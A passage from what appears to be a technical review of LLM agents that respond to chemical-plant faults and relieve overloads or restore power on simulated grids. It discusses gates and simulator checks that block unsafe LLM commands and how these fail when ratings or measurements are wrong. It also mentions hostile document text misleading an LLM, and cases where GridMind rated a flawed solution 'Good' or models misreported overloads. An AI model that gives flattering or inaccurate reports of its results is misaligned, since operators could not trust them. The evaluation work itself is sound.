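| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The simulation check mattered more when the LLM could keep intervening. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the column leaked. Without the check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes if nobody had acted. With the check, the system instead reduced the plant's throughput and the amount of liquid drawn from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

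With fewer interventions, the choice of check made little difference for GPT-5 nano. It also made little difference for two other small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, which had seven or eight stops with every check. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

Llama 3.2 improved far more with the rules than with the simulation. One reason is that rejecting a bad action doesn't supply a good one. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a check, but started the standby pump when it had to satisfy the rules. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured form and the feedback guided the model toward a usable command. The rules may therefore have helped more by improving Llama's proposals than by blocking bad ones.

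Reprompting will not help if every available action fails. In four scenarios, the column lost most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but if none did, the right decision was to shut down or call for help. The fallback needs to handle such cases well, because doing nothing would have let the plant deteriorate until its protective systems stopped it.

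### Unknown and misidentified faults

In the June 2026 experiments, the monitoring agent supplied the type of fault, and therefore its rough location, which removed a difficult part of an operator's job. In the larger acetone plant, a rule-based diagnosis program ranked a true fault first in only 14 of 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano and 18 for the larger GPT-5 mini. All three ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario.

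A wrong diagnosis could also make the simulation misleading. Suppose a faulty flow sensor makes a clear pipe look clogged. The LLM would propose the bypass, and the digital twin would test it on a simulated plant with a clogged pipe. In the simulation, the bypass would work and the main route would fail, which would appear to confirm the wrong diagnosis. In this case the plant would only use the bypass unnecessarily, but with other faults the wrong action could be dangerous.

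Faults that nobody has modeled are a bigger problem for the framework. The tutorial presents LLMs as a way to respond to faults that designers did not anticipate, since conventional methods already handle the expected ones. But all eight faults in the two June experiments were in the simulator, so the results provide little evidence about the situation in which an LLM would be most valuable. The digital twin could not simulate a new fault, so the system would have to fall back on its safety system or an operator, or else rely on a simulation of the wrong problem.

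### How much time a plant allows

Average run times in the June experiments ranged from 31 to 54 seconds, depending on the model and the fault. Individual LLM calls took only about two to four seconds. In the mixing plant, much of the remaining time went to searching the graph, simulating actions and repeating these steps for each stage of the process.

Engineers can compare such delays with the process safety time. In *Process Safety Time*, the industry association EEMUA defines this as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. A run of under a minute would fit within the 18 minutes at Louisville but would be far too slow for equipment that needs protection within milliseconds. Vyas and colleagues rule out such uses and leave fast control to conventional systems.

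Without intervention, the acetone plant's protective systems stopped it between 7 minutes and 3 hours after the first fault, so the time available to respond varied widely. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano with no check to 405 seconds for Mistral 7B with the simulation.

The plant stopped soonest when the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) after the fault. Detecting this fault took up to two minutes in a separate test, which leaves about 290 seconds to decide and act. GPT-5 nano averaged 28 seconds with the rules and 118 seconds with the simulation, so either would probably have been fast enough. Mistral 7B with the simulation would have been too slow. Faster computers would help, but the simulation also needs speeding up, since it took about 80% of GPT-5 nano's decision time when used as the check.

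These delays did not affect the results because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision. Their earlier heater experiment suggests that a running plant would also make the decisions slower. LLM responses took an average of 34 seconds with the real heaters and 12 seconds with a simulation that paused during each response. The real temperatures kept changing while the LLM was working, so the new readings conflicted with the expected ones and the LLM needed more reprompts.

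## Clearing overloads and voltage violations on simulated power grids

Several groups have asked LLM agents to relieve overloaded lines and correct voltage violations on standard test networks. Power grids are convenient for such tests because a single power flow calculation gives the result of opening a switch, and on a small network it takes well under a second. In a plant, predicting the effect of a new valve setting can mean simulating half an hour of operation.

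In simulations of an early system called Grid-Agent, the best LLMs cleared every problem they were given, though some solutions may have relied on batteries that an operator could not install during an incident. In one later, harder simulation, an agent fully repaired fewer than half of its cases, and in another, every LLM found fewer dangerous outages than a one-line rule did.

### How relieving one line can overload another

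A violation is a breach of a grid's operating limits. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (Zhang, 2025), which introduced Grid-Agent, distinguishes three kinds. A voltage violation occurs when the voltage at a bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect, leaves its permitted range, which is often within 5% of the normal value. A thermal violation occurs when a line carries more than its rating and can overheat. The third kind is a bus disconnected from the rest of the grid.

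Suppose three lines run side by side from a power station to a city that uses 300 megawatts (MW). The lines have the same electrical properties, so each carries 100 MW, whatever its rating. Line A can safely carry 90 MW, line B 140 and line C 160, so line A is 11% over its limit. If the operator opens (disconnects) line A, the other two lines carry 150 MW each, which is within line C's limit but 7% over line B's. Cutting the city's demand by 30 MW instead would bring every line down to 90 MW, but it would leave some customers without power.

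If line B could carry 155 MW, opening line A would have been the right choice. The command is the same in both cases, so judging it requires the ratings and a calculation of the new flows. The effects are harder to foresee on a larger network. In a 118-bus example from *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), losing one line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one bus to 92.8% of normal.

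### Grid-Agent's five agents

Grid-Agent, from August 2025, divides the work as follows:

1. A topology agent reads the network data and lists the violations.
2. A planner, which is the LLM, proposes a sequence of actions. Its prompt tells it to try switches first, then batteries, and to cut demand only as a last resort.
3. An executor applies the actions to a copy of the network, called a sandbox.
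4. A validator runs a new power flow on the copy. It checks that the violations have gone and that no new ones have appeared. If the plan has not improved the grid, the validator restores the copy and the planner tries again.
5. A summarizer explains the solution and saves it as a possible training example.

An LLM can read only a limited amount of text, so the system gives the planner every bus, line, load and generator only when the network is small. For a larger network, the planner gets a summary of the healthy parts and more detail about the violations and nearby equipment. The summary could leave out something important, such as line B's 140 MW rating in the three-line example, because line B is healthy until line A opens. The power flow would still reveal the new overload, because it runs on the full copy of the network. Zhang credits the summaries for the good results on the largest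 network but did not test the system without them.

### Success rates and run times

Zhang tested seven scenarios on a 30-bus transmission network, a small European distribution network and a 69-bus distribution feeder. The hardest had 29 violations at once. In two others, a fault had cut off buses, 5 in one and 13 in the other. Zhang used six LLMs as the planner, one at a time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini cleared all the violations in every run. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 succeeded in 81% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 63% and GPT-4.1-nano in 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than 6 seconds on average, while the two larger models took more than 16.

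Surprisingly, the larger models did worse, but this may be chance. Zhang does not give the number of runs, but the percentages match 13, 10 and 7 successes out of 16, and no smaller number of runs fits all three. With 16 runs each, two equally good models would score at least as far apart as 100% and 81% nearly a quarter of the time. A perfect score in 16 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%. GPT-4.1-nano's weakness is probably real. Zhang suspects that it failed partly because it hardly ever cut demand, even where nothing else would work.

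Zhang also counted how many violations each action cleared. Among the stronger performers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, clearing nearly three violations per action on average. Zhang writes that this significantly outperforms traditional approaches, which often deal with violations one by one. However, the experiments compare the LLMs only with each other, and a conventional optimizer might have needed as few actions or fewer in the same scenarios.

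### Actions an operator could take

An operator can open or close a remotely controlled switch within seconds, and can cut demand quickly if customers have agreed to it or the utility can disconnect them. Setting a battery's output is also fast, but Grid-Agent's planner chooses which bus to put the battery on as well. Installing a large battery takes months, and even one on a trailer takes hours to move and connect, so placing a battery is a sensible way to plan for next summer's peak but would not help with a line that is overheating now.

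Most of the LLMs favored switches and batteries, as instructed in the prompt. Zhang does not report how many scenarios the LLMs could have solved without a new battery, so the success rates don't show how well Grid-Agent would do in an incident. Rerunning the tests with the batteries in fixed places would show this. *Grid-Orch* (2026) has a similar limitation. When a user asks it to fix voltage violations, an optimization program chooses where to install capacitors, which raise the voltage, and the LLM explains the result.

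Two tests from 2026 without battery placement suggest that the task is harder than Grid-Agent's scores imply. Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent, in which GPT-4o adjusts generators, operates switches or cuts demand, then runs a power flow to check for remaining problems. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. Its success rate fell from 62% on a 14-bus network to 23% on a 57-bus one, where it often ran out of attempts. The same LLM repaired only 3 cases when it had to propose a single action without a simulator. GridDebugAgent had both a simulator and more actions, so the comparison can't show how much each helped.

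The other test, *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), covers grids in such bad condition that the power flow has no solution. The cause is always a shortage of reactive power, the part of power that supports voltage. An agent can change generator voltages, transformer settings and the state of existing capacitors, one small step at a time. Because a failed calculation gives no voltages to learn from, the simulator lowers demand across the whole grid until it finds a solution. If the simulator has to lower demand to 80% before an action but only to 90% after it, the action has helped, even though the grid still has no solution at full demand.

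Mansutti and colleagues tried seven LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models generally did better when they could test actions than when they had to give the whole plan at once. Dividing the work among three LLM roles raised the cost without reliably improving the results, which is a reason to doubt that Grid-Agent needs five agents. The benchmark counts a solution as successful if it satisfies the other limits, even if voltages are outside the normal range. The researchers kept only cases that an ordinary search program could solve using the same actions available to the LLMs, so the LLMs could match the program's success rate but not exceed it.

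### What Grid-Agent's validator computes

Later papers describe Grid-Agent's check differently. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) calls it an "LM sandbox", its term for a test environment in which a language model imitates the results of actions. Such a check would be weak, because a model that wrongly predicts that opening line A is safe might also wrongly report safe power flows on lines B and C.

Zhang's own description does not support that label, because the validator gets its results from a numerical power flow solver and the six LLMs served only as planners. Rojas and colleagues classify Grid-Agent more accurately, as a sandbox built on pandapower, an open-source power flow program, with "partial" verification.

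According to the text of Zhang's paper, the validator undoes any plan that fails to improve the grid, but the printed algorithm has no such step. It keeps the changed network, lists the violations again and prompts the LLM for another plan. After the maximum number of rounds, it returns the network even if some violations remain. A user who took that output as an approved plan could end up with a grid that is still overloaded.

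Undoing failed plans is not always better, though. In the three-line example, opening line A leaves one line overloaded, the same number as before, so a validator that counts violations would undo it. But with line A open, cutting demand by 20 MW brings lines B and C down to 140 MW each, which both can carry. With line A in service, the cut would have to be 30 MW. A planner can still find the smaller cut by proposing both actions together, because the validator judges the plan as a whole. If the planner proposes them one at a time, the first is undone before the second is tried.

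### Opening lines during a wildfire shutoff

When strong winds raise the risk of wildfire, some utilities turn off power lines that could start one. The remaining lines then carry more power, and the operator may have to cut off customers to avoid overloading those lines. Opening a few more lines can sometimes reduce these cuts by steering power away from a weak line, as opening line A would do if line B were strong enough. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to choose up to three additional lines to open on a simulated network with 118 buses and 186 lines. Unlike Grid-Agent's battery placement, opening lines is an action an operator could take during an event.

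The researchers first trained the LLM to copy an optimizer's choices of which lines to open. For each of 200 shutoff scenarios, divided between training and testing, the optimizer minimized the cost of generation plus a penalty for cutting off customers. It used DC power flow, which leaves out voltages, so the researchers added a second round of training. They had the LLM propose several plans for a scenario, ran an AC power flow on each, and formed 440 pairs in which one plan gave clearly better voltages than the other. They then trained the LLM to favor the better plan in each pair.

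The LLM can answer only with a list of lines to open or an instruction to do nothing. Software then checks that the format is correct, that the list has no more than three lines, and that the shutoff has not already disconnected any of them. In a variant that generates several plans, the software also tests each with a DC power flow and, if there is time, an AC one, then picks the plan with the best score. If no plan passes, the software does nothing, which avoids making things worse but does not fix the existing overloads and power cuts.

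Training reduced the share of the LLM's plans that left the grid with no AC power flow solution from half to less than 10%. The plans also cost less, and the second round of training further improved typical voltages. But a small conventional neural network trained on the same examples had the fewest failures. Its plans were typically low-cost too, although occasionally one was very expensive.

The voltage score is also an imperfect measure of safety because it adds up how far each bus is from its normal voltage, including deviations within the permitted range. Ten buses at 97% of normal, which is acceptable, would score 0.30, while a single bus at a dangerous 80% would score 0.20 and appear better.

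Chehade and Zhu do not report how close the LLM's plans came to the optimizer's, even though the optimizer's plans were available. They justify using an LLM by saying that the optimizer can be too slow in an emergency, but they give no running times for either, so the speed advantage is still an assumption. The LLM also gets less information than the optimizer. Its prompt lists which lines are out of service and which it may open, but not the line ratings or the demand at each bus. It can learn good choices for one network under fixed conditions, but it can't adjust its plans when demand changes, as the optimizer can.

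### A limited budget and a hidden evaluator

Grid-Agent's validator checks the grid as it stands after the plan. Operators also need to know what would happen if more equipment failed, but they cannot test every combination, since a grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs of line failures. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent decides what to simulate.

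The June 2026 pilot uses a 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of failures. An agent may simulate only 80 of these pairs and must then report the 20 it considers most severe. A hidden evaluator calculates all 1,035 and compares the agent's list with the actual 20 most severe. The agent gets credit only for pairs it both simulated and reported, so it can't score by guessing or by giving a persuasive explanation.

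The agents also have two tools that rank the pairs without using any of the budget. One puts pairs of heavily loaded lines first, and the other roughly estimates where the power would go after each failure. The table compares four LLMs with simple programs that used the same tools. Each figure is an average over eight versions of the network with different demand and generation. The last column gives the severity of the worst simulated pair, as a percentage of the severity of the true worst pair.

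| Agent | Pairs simulated | Worst 20 simulated | Worst 20 simulated and reported | Severity of worst pair simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% | 30% | 96% |
| Mix of three rankings | 80 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% | 8% | 90% |
| Estimated flows after failure | 80 | 8% | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% | 8% | 93% |
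| Command-R 35B | 19 | 13% | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28 | 1% | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 found about 6 of the worst 20 pairs, though this varied widely between versions. It could have found more than 10 by simulating the first 80 pairs in the ranking from one of its tools. Qwen3.5 scored exactly the same as the program that used the other ranking, which suggests that it followed that tool. Neither model had been told which ranking was better. An engineer who knew that heavily loaded lines cause the most trouble on this network would have beaten both models without an LLM.

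The smaller models had more basic problems. Mistral-Nemo stopped after using about a third of its budget. Command-R found some severe pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs. Detecting this gap required grading both its simulations and its final answers.

The agents also had a tool for shifting generation in advance to reduce the damage from a dangerous pair of failures, but none of the LLMs used it. A simple program that used it lowered the average severity of the worst 20 pairs by 8%. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about whether LLMs can choose good preventive actions. It also uses DC power flow, so a pair of failures that caused a voltage collapse without overloading any line would look harmless.

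The benchmark's proposed false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs that an agent fails to report with evidence, needs adjusting. The pilot counts 52 pairs as dangerous but accepts only 20 in a report, so even a perfect agent would miss 32 and have a false-safe rate of 62%.

### Reporting a violation or blocking the action

A hidden evaluator grades an agent afterwards, so it cannot stop a bad action. Other safeguards depend on how the power-flow solver connects to the controls. For example, if an LLM proposes opening line A, the solver may calculate that this would load line B to 107% of its rating. In one design, the LLM receives this result and summarizes it for the operator, who relies on the LLM to mention the overload and explain that it matters. In the other, a gate compares the result with the limit and blocks the command, regardless of what the LLM writes.

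GridMind belongs to the first kind. It lets engineers ask questions in plain language, runs a solver and reports the results. In a sample run, demand was 4,242 MW but the generators produced only 3,868 MW. A real grid could not run with this 9% shortfall unless it imported the rest. Jin and colleagues describe a check that should start a recovery procedure when power is even slightly out of balance, but the run continued. GridMind's answer mentioned the gap as a possible reporting error, but rated the solution's convergence "Good" and listed no violations. A careful engineer would probably investigate the gap, but one in a hurry might miss it by reading only the rating.

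Using a solver also doesn't ensure that the LLM reports the right results. Jin and colleagues asked six models for the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line and had a worst overload of 165%. Either the other five models missed the worst overload or GPT-5 Mini reported a wrong one, and Jin and colleagues don't establish which.

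In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) make the same distinction when comparing control-room assistants. They count a safeguard as fully present only if it can reject or block something, and give GridMind partial credit because it checks results without blocking actions. Their own system blocks certain tools until an operator approves them, but it only reports predicted overloads in its answer and does not block actions because of them.

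Chowdhury and Li's software for restoring power goes further by refusing any action that fails the AC power flow check. Rafy applies a similar rule to commands such as opening a line, and passes rejected commands to a person or another controller. Grid-Agent would need a check like this between its sandbox and any real switch, because its published algorithm can return a network with violations. GridDebugAgent would need one too, because it repaired 22 of its 39 cases only partly or not at all.

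As in the acetone plant, though, rejecting a bad action does not produce a better one. Line A would still be 11% over its limit. Protective equipment might then disconnect it automatically, which would overload line B anyway.

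## Restoring load on distribution feeders after an outage

When protective equipment disconnects a line on a distribution feeder, every customer beyond it usually loses power, because most feeders branch like a tree and each customer has only one path to the substation. Neighboring feeders often meet at a tie switch, which is normally open. Closing it can bring in power from the neighboring feeder.

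Some utilities already restore load automatically, without an LLM. As National Grid describes it, software opens switches on either side of the fault, then closes tie switches to reconnect customers outside the damaged section. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR). Entergy, a US utility, reports in *Self-healing networks improve reliability for more than 500,000 customers* that automatic switching on its feeders avoided 188,792 customer interruptions in 293 events in 2025.

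A storm that breaks several lines at once is harder, because the operator has to decide what to repair, switch and reconnect first. Chowdhury and Li published a framework in November 2026 that uses LLM agents to plan this sequence. In simulations of three networks, it restored more high-priority load than reinforcement learning, and usually slightly more than a search program without an LLM. The researchers did not compare it with an optimizer, although optimizers have planned restoration on feeders of similar size within seconds or minutes.

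### Four actions

The list of actions that the LLM agents may choose from depends on the current state of the grid:

- serve a load, if a live path already connects it to a power source;
- repair a line section that has failed;
- close a tie switch that is open;
- start a local generator that is not yet running.

If a fallen line has cut off a clinic, "serve the clinic" appears on the list of allowed actions only after another action has created a live path to the clinic. The software rejects any action not on the list, so the agents can't add a new battery, whereas Grid-Agent's planner could.

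The framework reconnects loads one at a time, but Fobes, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Load Block Modeling in Distribution Systems* that many feeders have no way to switch individual customers, so closing a switch powers a whole block of loads. On a modified 13-bus feeder cut off from the main grid, their optimizer delivered 6.7 megawatt-hours when it could switch each load separately and 1.9 when it had to switch whole blocks. It delivered 0.9 when each powered area also needed a generator able to set the voltage and frequency by itself, which many local generators cannot do.

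Some switches are also unsafe to operate while live. In *Switching Device-Cognizant Sequential Distribution System Restoration* (2020), an optimizer that treated all switches alike found a plan with six operations. When it accounted for switch types, the plan needed eight, because one switch could not close until another had cut the power. Closing a tie switch can also create a loop, which operators normally have to avoid. Chowdhury and Li's framework has no action for opening a switch and does not check for loops.

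Finally, each action counts as one step, however long it takes. Closing a remote switch may take a minute, while the 2020 study assumed that repairs take between 30 minutes and 3 hours. Ten steps could therefore take anywhere from ten minutes to more than a day.

### One decision step

Five LLM agents share the planning. One decision works as follows:

1. The software lists the possible actions, scores them and keeps a shortlist.
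2. A guidance agent suggests which types of action to favor and how far to look ahead, up to six steps.
3. A planning agent writes four to six plans, each with three to six actions from the shortlist. Its prompt asks for variety, such as one plan that starts with repairs and another that starts with reconnecting loads.
4. The software runs each plan on a copy of the network, with an AC power flow after every action. Voltages must stay within 5% of normal and no line may exceed its rating.
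5. A decision agent reads the results and picks a plan.
6. The software carries out the plan's first action, checks the grid again and returns to step 1.

A memory agent records which actions recently worked or failed, and an explanation agent describes the choice to the operator. If an LLM's answer is missing or invalid, ordinary software writes the plans or picks the one with the best score.

Suppose a line has 100 kilowatts (kW) to spare, and a clinic that needs 60 kW and a shop that needs 90 kW are waiting for power. A local generator could supply another 80 kW. A plan to reconnect the shop and then the clinic fails at the second action, because the shop and clinic together need 150 kW. The line stays within its limit if the plan is to reconnect the clinic, start the generator and then reconnect the shop. The framework would reconnect the clinic and then plan again, so the clinic would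 still have power if the generator failed to start.

This lookahead is limited because a plan can include only actions that are already possible when the agent writes it. If a broken line has cut off the clinic, the planning agent can't propose to repair the line and then serve the clinic, because serving the clinic is not yet on the list. Chowdhury and Li mention short rollouts that might reveal the benefit of the repair, but they don't explain how these rollouts continue a plan. Otherwise, such a repair is credited mainly through the score that produces the shortlist.

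### A ranking that depends on the unit

The score for an action is

S = 0.40·O + 0.25·U + 0.35·C

O is the load that the action reconnects immediately, multiplied by a priority weight. U is the additional load that the action brings within reach of a live source. C is 1 if the action reconnects a critical load and 0 otherwise.

In this example, the clinic is a critical load and the shop is an ordinary one, and both have a priority weight of 1. Reconnecting either one does not make any other load reachable, so U is 0 for both.

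| Unit | Clinic | Shop | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilowatts | 0.40 × 60 + 0.35 = 24.35 | 0.40 × 90 = 36 | Shop |
| Megawatts | 0.40 × 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.374 | 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.036 | Clinic |

The order flips because changing the unit changes O but not C. Being critical counts as much as 0.875 units of weighted load (0.35/0.40). If load is measured in kilowatts, that is 0.875 kW, about 1% of the shop's demand. If it is measured in megawatts, that is 875 kW, nearly ten times the shop's demand. Chowdhury and Li give critical loads the highest priority weights, which makes a flip less likely. If the clinic's weight were 1.5 times the shop's, the clinic would come first in either unit.

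The paper gives O and U only in "load units", which are most likely megawatts. Chowdhury and Li built their networks in pandapower, whose *Load* documentation specifies demand in megawatts. The size of the results also suggests megawatts, since the full system restored between 0.51 and 1.19 units of critical load on average. In kilowatts, this would be about the demand of one house. The values could instead be fractions of a reference load that the paper does not give.

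If load is measured in megawatts, critical loads that are ready to reconnect nearly always come first, as the researchers presumably intended. But a repair that opens the only route to a critical load scores no higher because the load is critical. A repair that brings only the 60 kW clinic within reach scores 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, less than half the shop's 0.036. If enough ordinary loads are waiting, the repair could drop off the shortlist, and the agents would be unable to plan it. How likely this is depends on the length of the shortlist, which Chowdhury and Li do not report. Dividing O and U by the network's total load would remove the dependence on units, and giving critical loads extra weight in U would raise the scores of repairs that open routes to them.

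### Results on three networks

Chowdhury and Li tested the framework on standard 33-bus and 69-bus feeders and a 118-bus network, using GPT-5.4 for all the agents. Each network had 25 test scenarios with different demand, priorities and damage, and each method could take either 10 or 15 actions. The table gives the average weighted load restored, followed by the average critical load restored.

| Network | Actions allowed | Full system | Search without an LLM | Single LLM agent |
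|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-bus | 10 | 2.82 / 0.53 | 2.73 / 0.50 | 2.55 / 0.38 |
| 33-bus | 15 | 4.10 / 0.51 | 3.97 / 0.51 | 3.88 / 0.48 |
| 69-bus | 10 | 3.20 / 0.93 | 3.01 / 0.87 | 2.38 / 0.36 |
| 69-bus | 15 | 4.28 / 1.19 | 4.01 / 1.12 | 3.51 / 0.52 |
| 118-bus | 10 | 3.23 / 0.67 | 2.47 / 0.61 | 2.26 / 0.28 |
| 118-bus | 15 | 4.63 / 0.94 | 4.47 / 0.91 | 3.32 / 0.44 |

The full system restored 3–7% more weighted load than the search program in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the 118-bus network with 10 actions, it restored 31% more, but this lead shrank to 4% with 15 actions. Chowdhury and Li don't report how much the results varied between scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether the small leads are real. On the 33-bus feeder, the full system restored slightly less critical load with 15 actions than with 10, and this drop of 0.02 is nearly as large as its 0.03 lead over the search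 program. However, it led on weighted load in all six settings, which would be a little surprising if the two methods were equally good.

The two reinforcement learning programs did worse. With 10 actions, the better one restored 25–33% less weighted load than the full system. They may have been weak examples of the method, because one of them restored less load with 15 actions than with 10 on the 69-bus feeder.

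The paper does not report how many voltage or line violations occurred. The software cancels any action that would break a limit, so the final state of the grid should always be acceptable in the simulation. A count of canceled actions would show how often the LLM agents chose badly. The paper does report that every agent's answers on the 118-bus network had a valid format, but a correctly formatted answer can still contain a poor plan.

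A run took from 9 minutes, for 10 actions on the 33-bus feeder, to 48 minutes, for 15 actions on the 118-bus network, or one to three minutes per action. That delay matters little before a two-hour repair but is slow for closing a switch. Most of the time probably goes to simulation, since with 10 actions the single LLM agent took nearly four times as long on the 118-bus network as on the 33-bus feeder, despite processing less text. LLM fees were about $0.42 per scenario for the full system and $0.17 for the single agent.

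### What the LLM adds

The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of actions in the simulator and runs more rollouts of those that look promising. It restored more weighted load and more critical load than the single LLM agent in all six settings.

The full system restored about 26% more weighted load than the single agent on average. Chowdhury and Li attribute this to dividing the work among several agents, but the prompts suggest another explanation. The single agent has to write its plans and choose one in the same answer, so it apparently chooses before the software has simulated any of them. In the full system, the decision agent receives the simulation results before it chooses. Those results would show, for example, that serving the shop and then the clinic overloads the line, which the single agent would have to predict without a simulation.

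A fairer test would let the single agent write its plans, read the results and then choose. Mansutti and colleagues gave their single agent this kind of feedback and found no reliable benefit from dividing the work among three LLM roles. On their 89-bus network, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 solved every case with one agent, which left no room for improvement. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 98% of cases with one agent but only 87% with three roles. The task was different and the researchers ran each case only once, but the result makes it more doubtful that the division of labor explains Chowdhury and Li's gains.

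Replacing the decision agent with the framework's fallback scoring rule would also help show what the LLM contributes. If the results stayed the same, the LLM's contribution would be to suggest good plans for the software to test. For a fair comparison, the search program would need the same number of simulations, but Chowdhury and Li do not report how many it had.

### Simple rules with unreliable reports

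LLMs might have a greater advantage when information is incomplete, since they can read reports of different kinds. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, tested this on 800 simulated outages. The agents had to work from customer calls, fault indicators and sensor readings, some of them missing or wrong. The researchers measured regret, which compares the cost of an outage under the agent's plan with the lowest cost that a search program found:

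regret = (agent's cost − lowest cost) / (cost of doing nothing − lowest cost)

A plan's penalty is the energy that customers go without over four hours, with extra weight for some types of customer. If the penalty is 1,000 for doing nothing, 200 for the best plan and 280 for the agent's plan, the regret is (280 − 200)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.1.

With noisy reports, an idealized set of FLISR rules had an average regret of 0.054. A greedy program, which always takes the action that looks best at the moment, had 0.060, and the best LLM had 0.089. The five LLMs were small open models released in 2024 and early 2025, so current models would probably do better. But the rules run quickly and take little compute, and any LLM system for this job should have to beat them.

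The averages also hide some very bad outcomes. Each LLM matched the best plan in at least half of its runs, but in the worst 5% of runs even the best model's regret was at least 0.81, close to that of doing nothing. Chowdhury and Li report only averages over 25 scenarios, which could hide similar failures.

*FLARE* also counts unsafe proposals, which Chowdhury and Li did not report. A power flow check and rules about loops and faults rejected 15,706 actions. When the researchers replayed these actions without the check, 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. This is good evidence that an LLM needs a power flow check even when it can choose only from a short menu of switch operations. Ranking the options for the LLM helped less reliably. Without the ranking, average regret rose by about 0.07 for three of the models but fell slightly for the other two.

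### The case for an optimizer

An optimizer can prove how close its plan is to the best possible one under the stated assumptions, which neither an LLM nor a simple rule can do. Fobes and colleagues planned 48 time steps of restoration on a model of a real utility feeder with 374 buses and 40 switches. When loads had to switch in blocks, the optimizer found a plan within 0.01% of the best in just under four minutes. In the 2020 study, finding the switching plans for a 123-bus feeder took 11 and 19 seconds. The problems and computers differed from Chowdhury and Li's, but these times cast doubt on the idea that optimizers are too slow for feeders of this size.

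Chowdhury and Li's concern has some basis. When Fobes and colleagues let the optimizer switch each load separately, as the LLM framework does, it had not finished after 50 minutes, and its plan could still have been 11.8% short of the best. Their optimizer also used a linear approximation of the power flow. Cho and Zhu (2026), in *Distribution Grid Reconfiguration and Restoration via Linearizable Multi-phase Power Flow Modeling*, measured how such approximations affect plans for the order of up to six line repairs on a 123-bus feeder. A simple linear model was the fastest, but its plans more often failed the full AC check. Plans from a more detailed approximation, which they trained with a neural network, served at least 96% as much energy as those from the full AC optimizer and took about a tenth of the time to compute. An operator could use such a fast optimizer to propose a plan and then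 check it with AC power flow, as Chowdhury and Li do with their LLM's plans.

Their other argument for an LLM is that optimizers don't explain their choices. In their sample explanation, the framework recommends reconnecting load 5 first. The stated reasons are that the plan restores a critical load without overloading any lines, and that the alternatives restored a smaller weighted load or no critical load. An operator could use this explanation, but nearly all of it restates figures from the simulation, which a simple template could also do. The explanation also compares the plan only with the few others that the LLM wrote, so it can't rule out a better plan that the LLM missed.

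An LLM can instead explain a plan made by an optimizer. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions of the form "why this and not that?". The system adds the user's alternative to the problem as a requirement, software finds a minimal set of constraints that prevents a better solution, and an LLM puts those constraints into words. If an operator asked why the shop has to wait, the answer would be that the clinic and shop together need 150 kW and the line has only 100 kW to spare.

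Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on project schedules and university degree plans, where it gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors than an LLM without this information. They did not test it on power grids, but *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) already uses an optimizer to choose which failed grid sensors to restore and an LLM to explain the choice.

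## How a simulator check fails when its limits or data are wrong

A dangerous action can pass a power flow check if the line ratings, measurements or network map are wrong. The simulation then doesn't match the real network, as with the plant faults that nobody had modeled.

In simulation, Rafy's TwinGridShield released no unsafe actions when its model matched the grid exactly, but it released 30% of unsafe actions when every line could carry 20% less than its recorded rating. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, gave a similar gate the same false measurements that the agent relied on, and the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. Using readings from separate meters cut this to 3%, but the gate also blocked about a fifth of the safe requests, all of which were close to the limit.

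### TwinGridShield's release rule

In TwinGridShield, which Rafy published in August 2026, the LLM cannot operate equipment directly. It sends a command in a fixed format to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some of the load at a bus, or do nothing. The gate applies this action, a, to a copy of the grid's present state, x, and calculates the new state, f(x, a). The rule is:

release a only if a is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S

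S is the set of states that satisfy all the limits in the gate. The grid must stay connected, every line and generator must stay within its limits, and the disconnected load must not exceed a set maximum. If an action fails this check, the gate blocks it and lists the limits it would have broken.

The gate calculates f with a DC power flow, which treats the flow on each line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. A complete check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases on a small test network. Because the gate checks only the effect of a command, it applies the same check whether the LLM made a mistake or hostile text in a document misled it.

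Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

- every command passes through the gate;
- the equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases;
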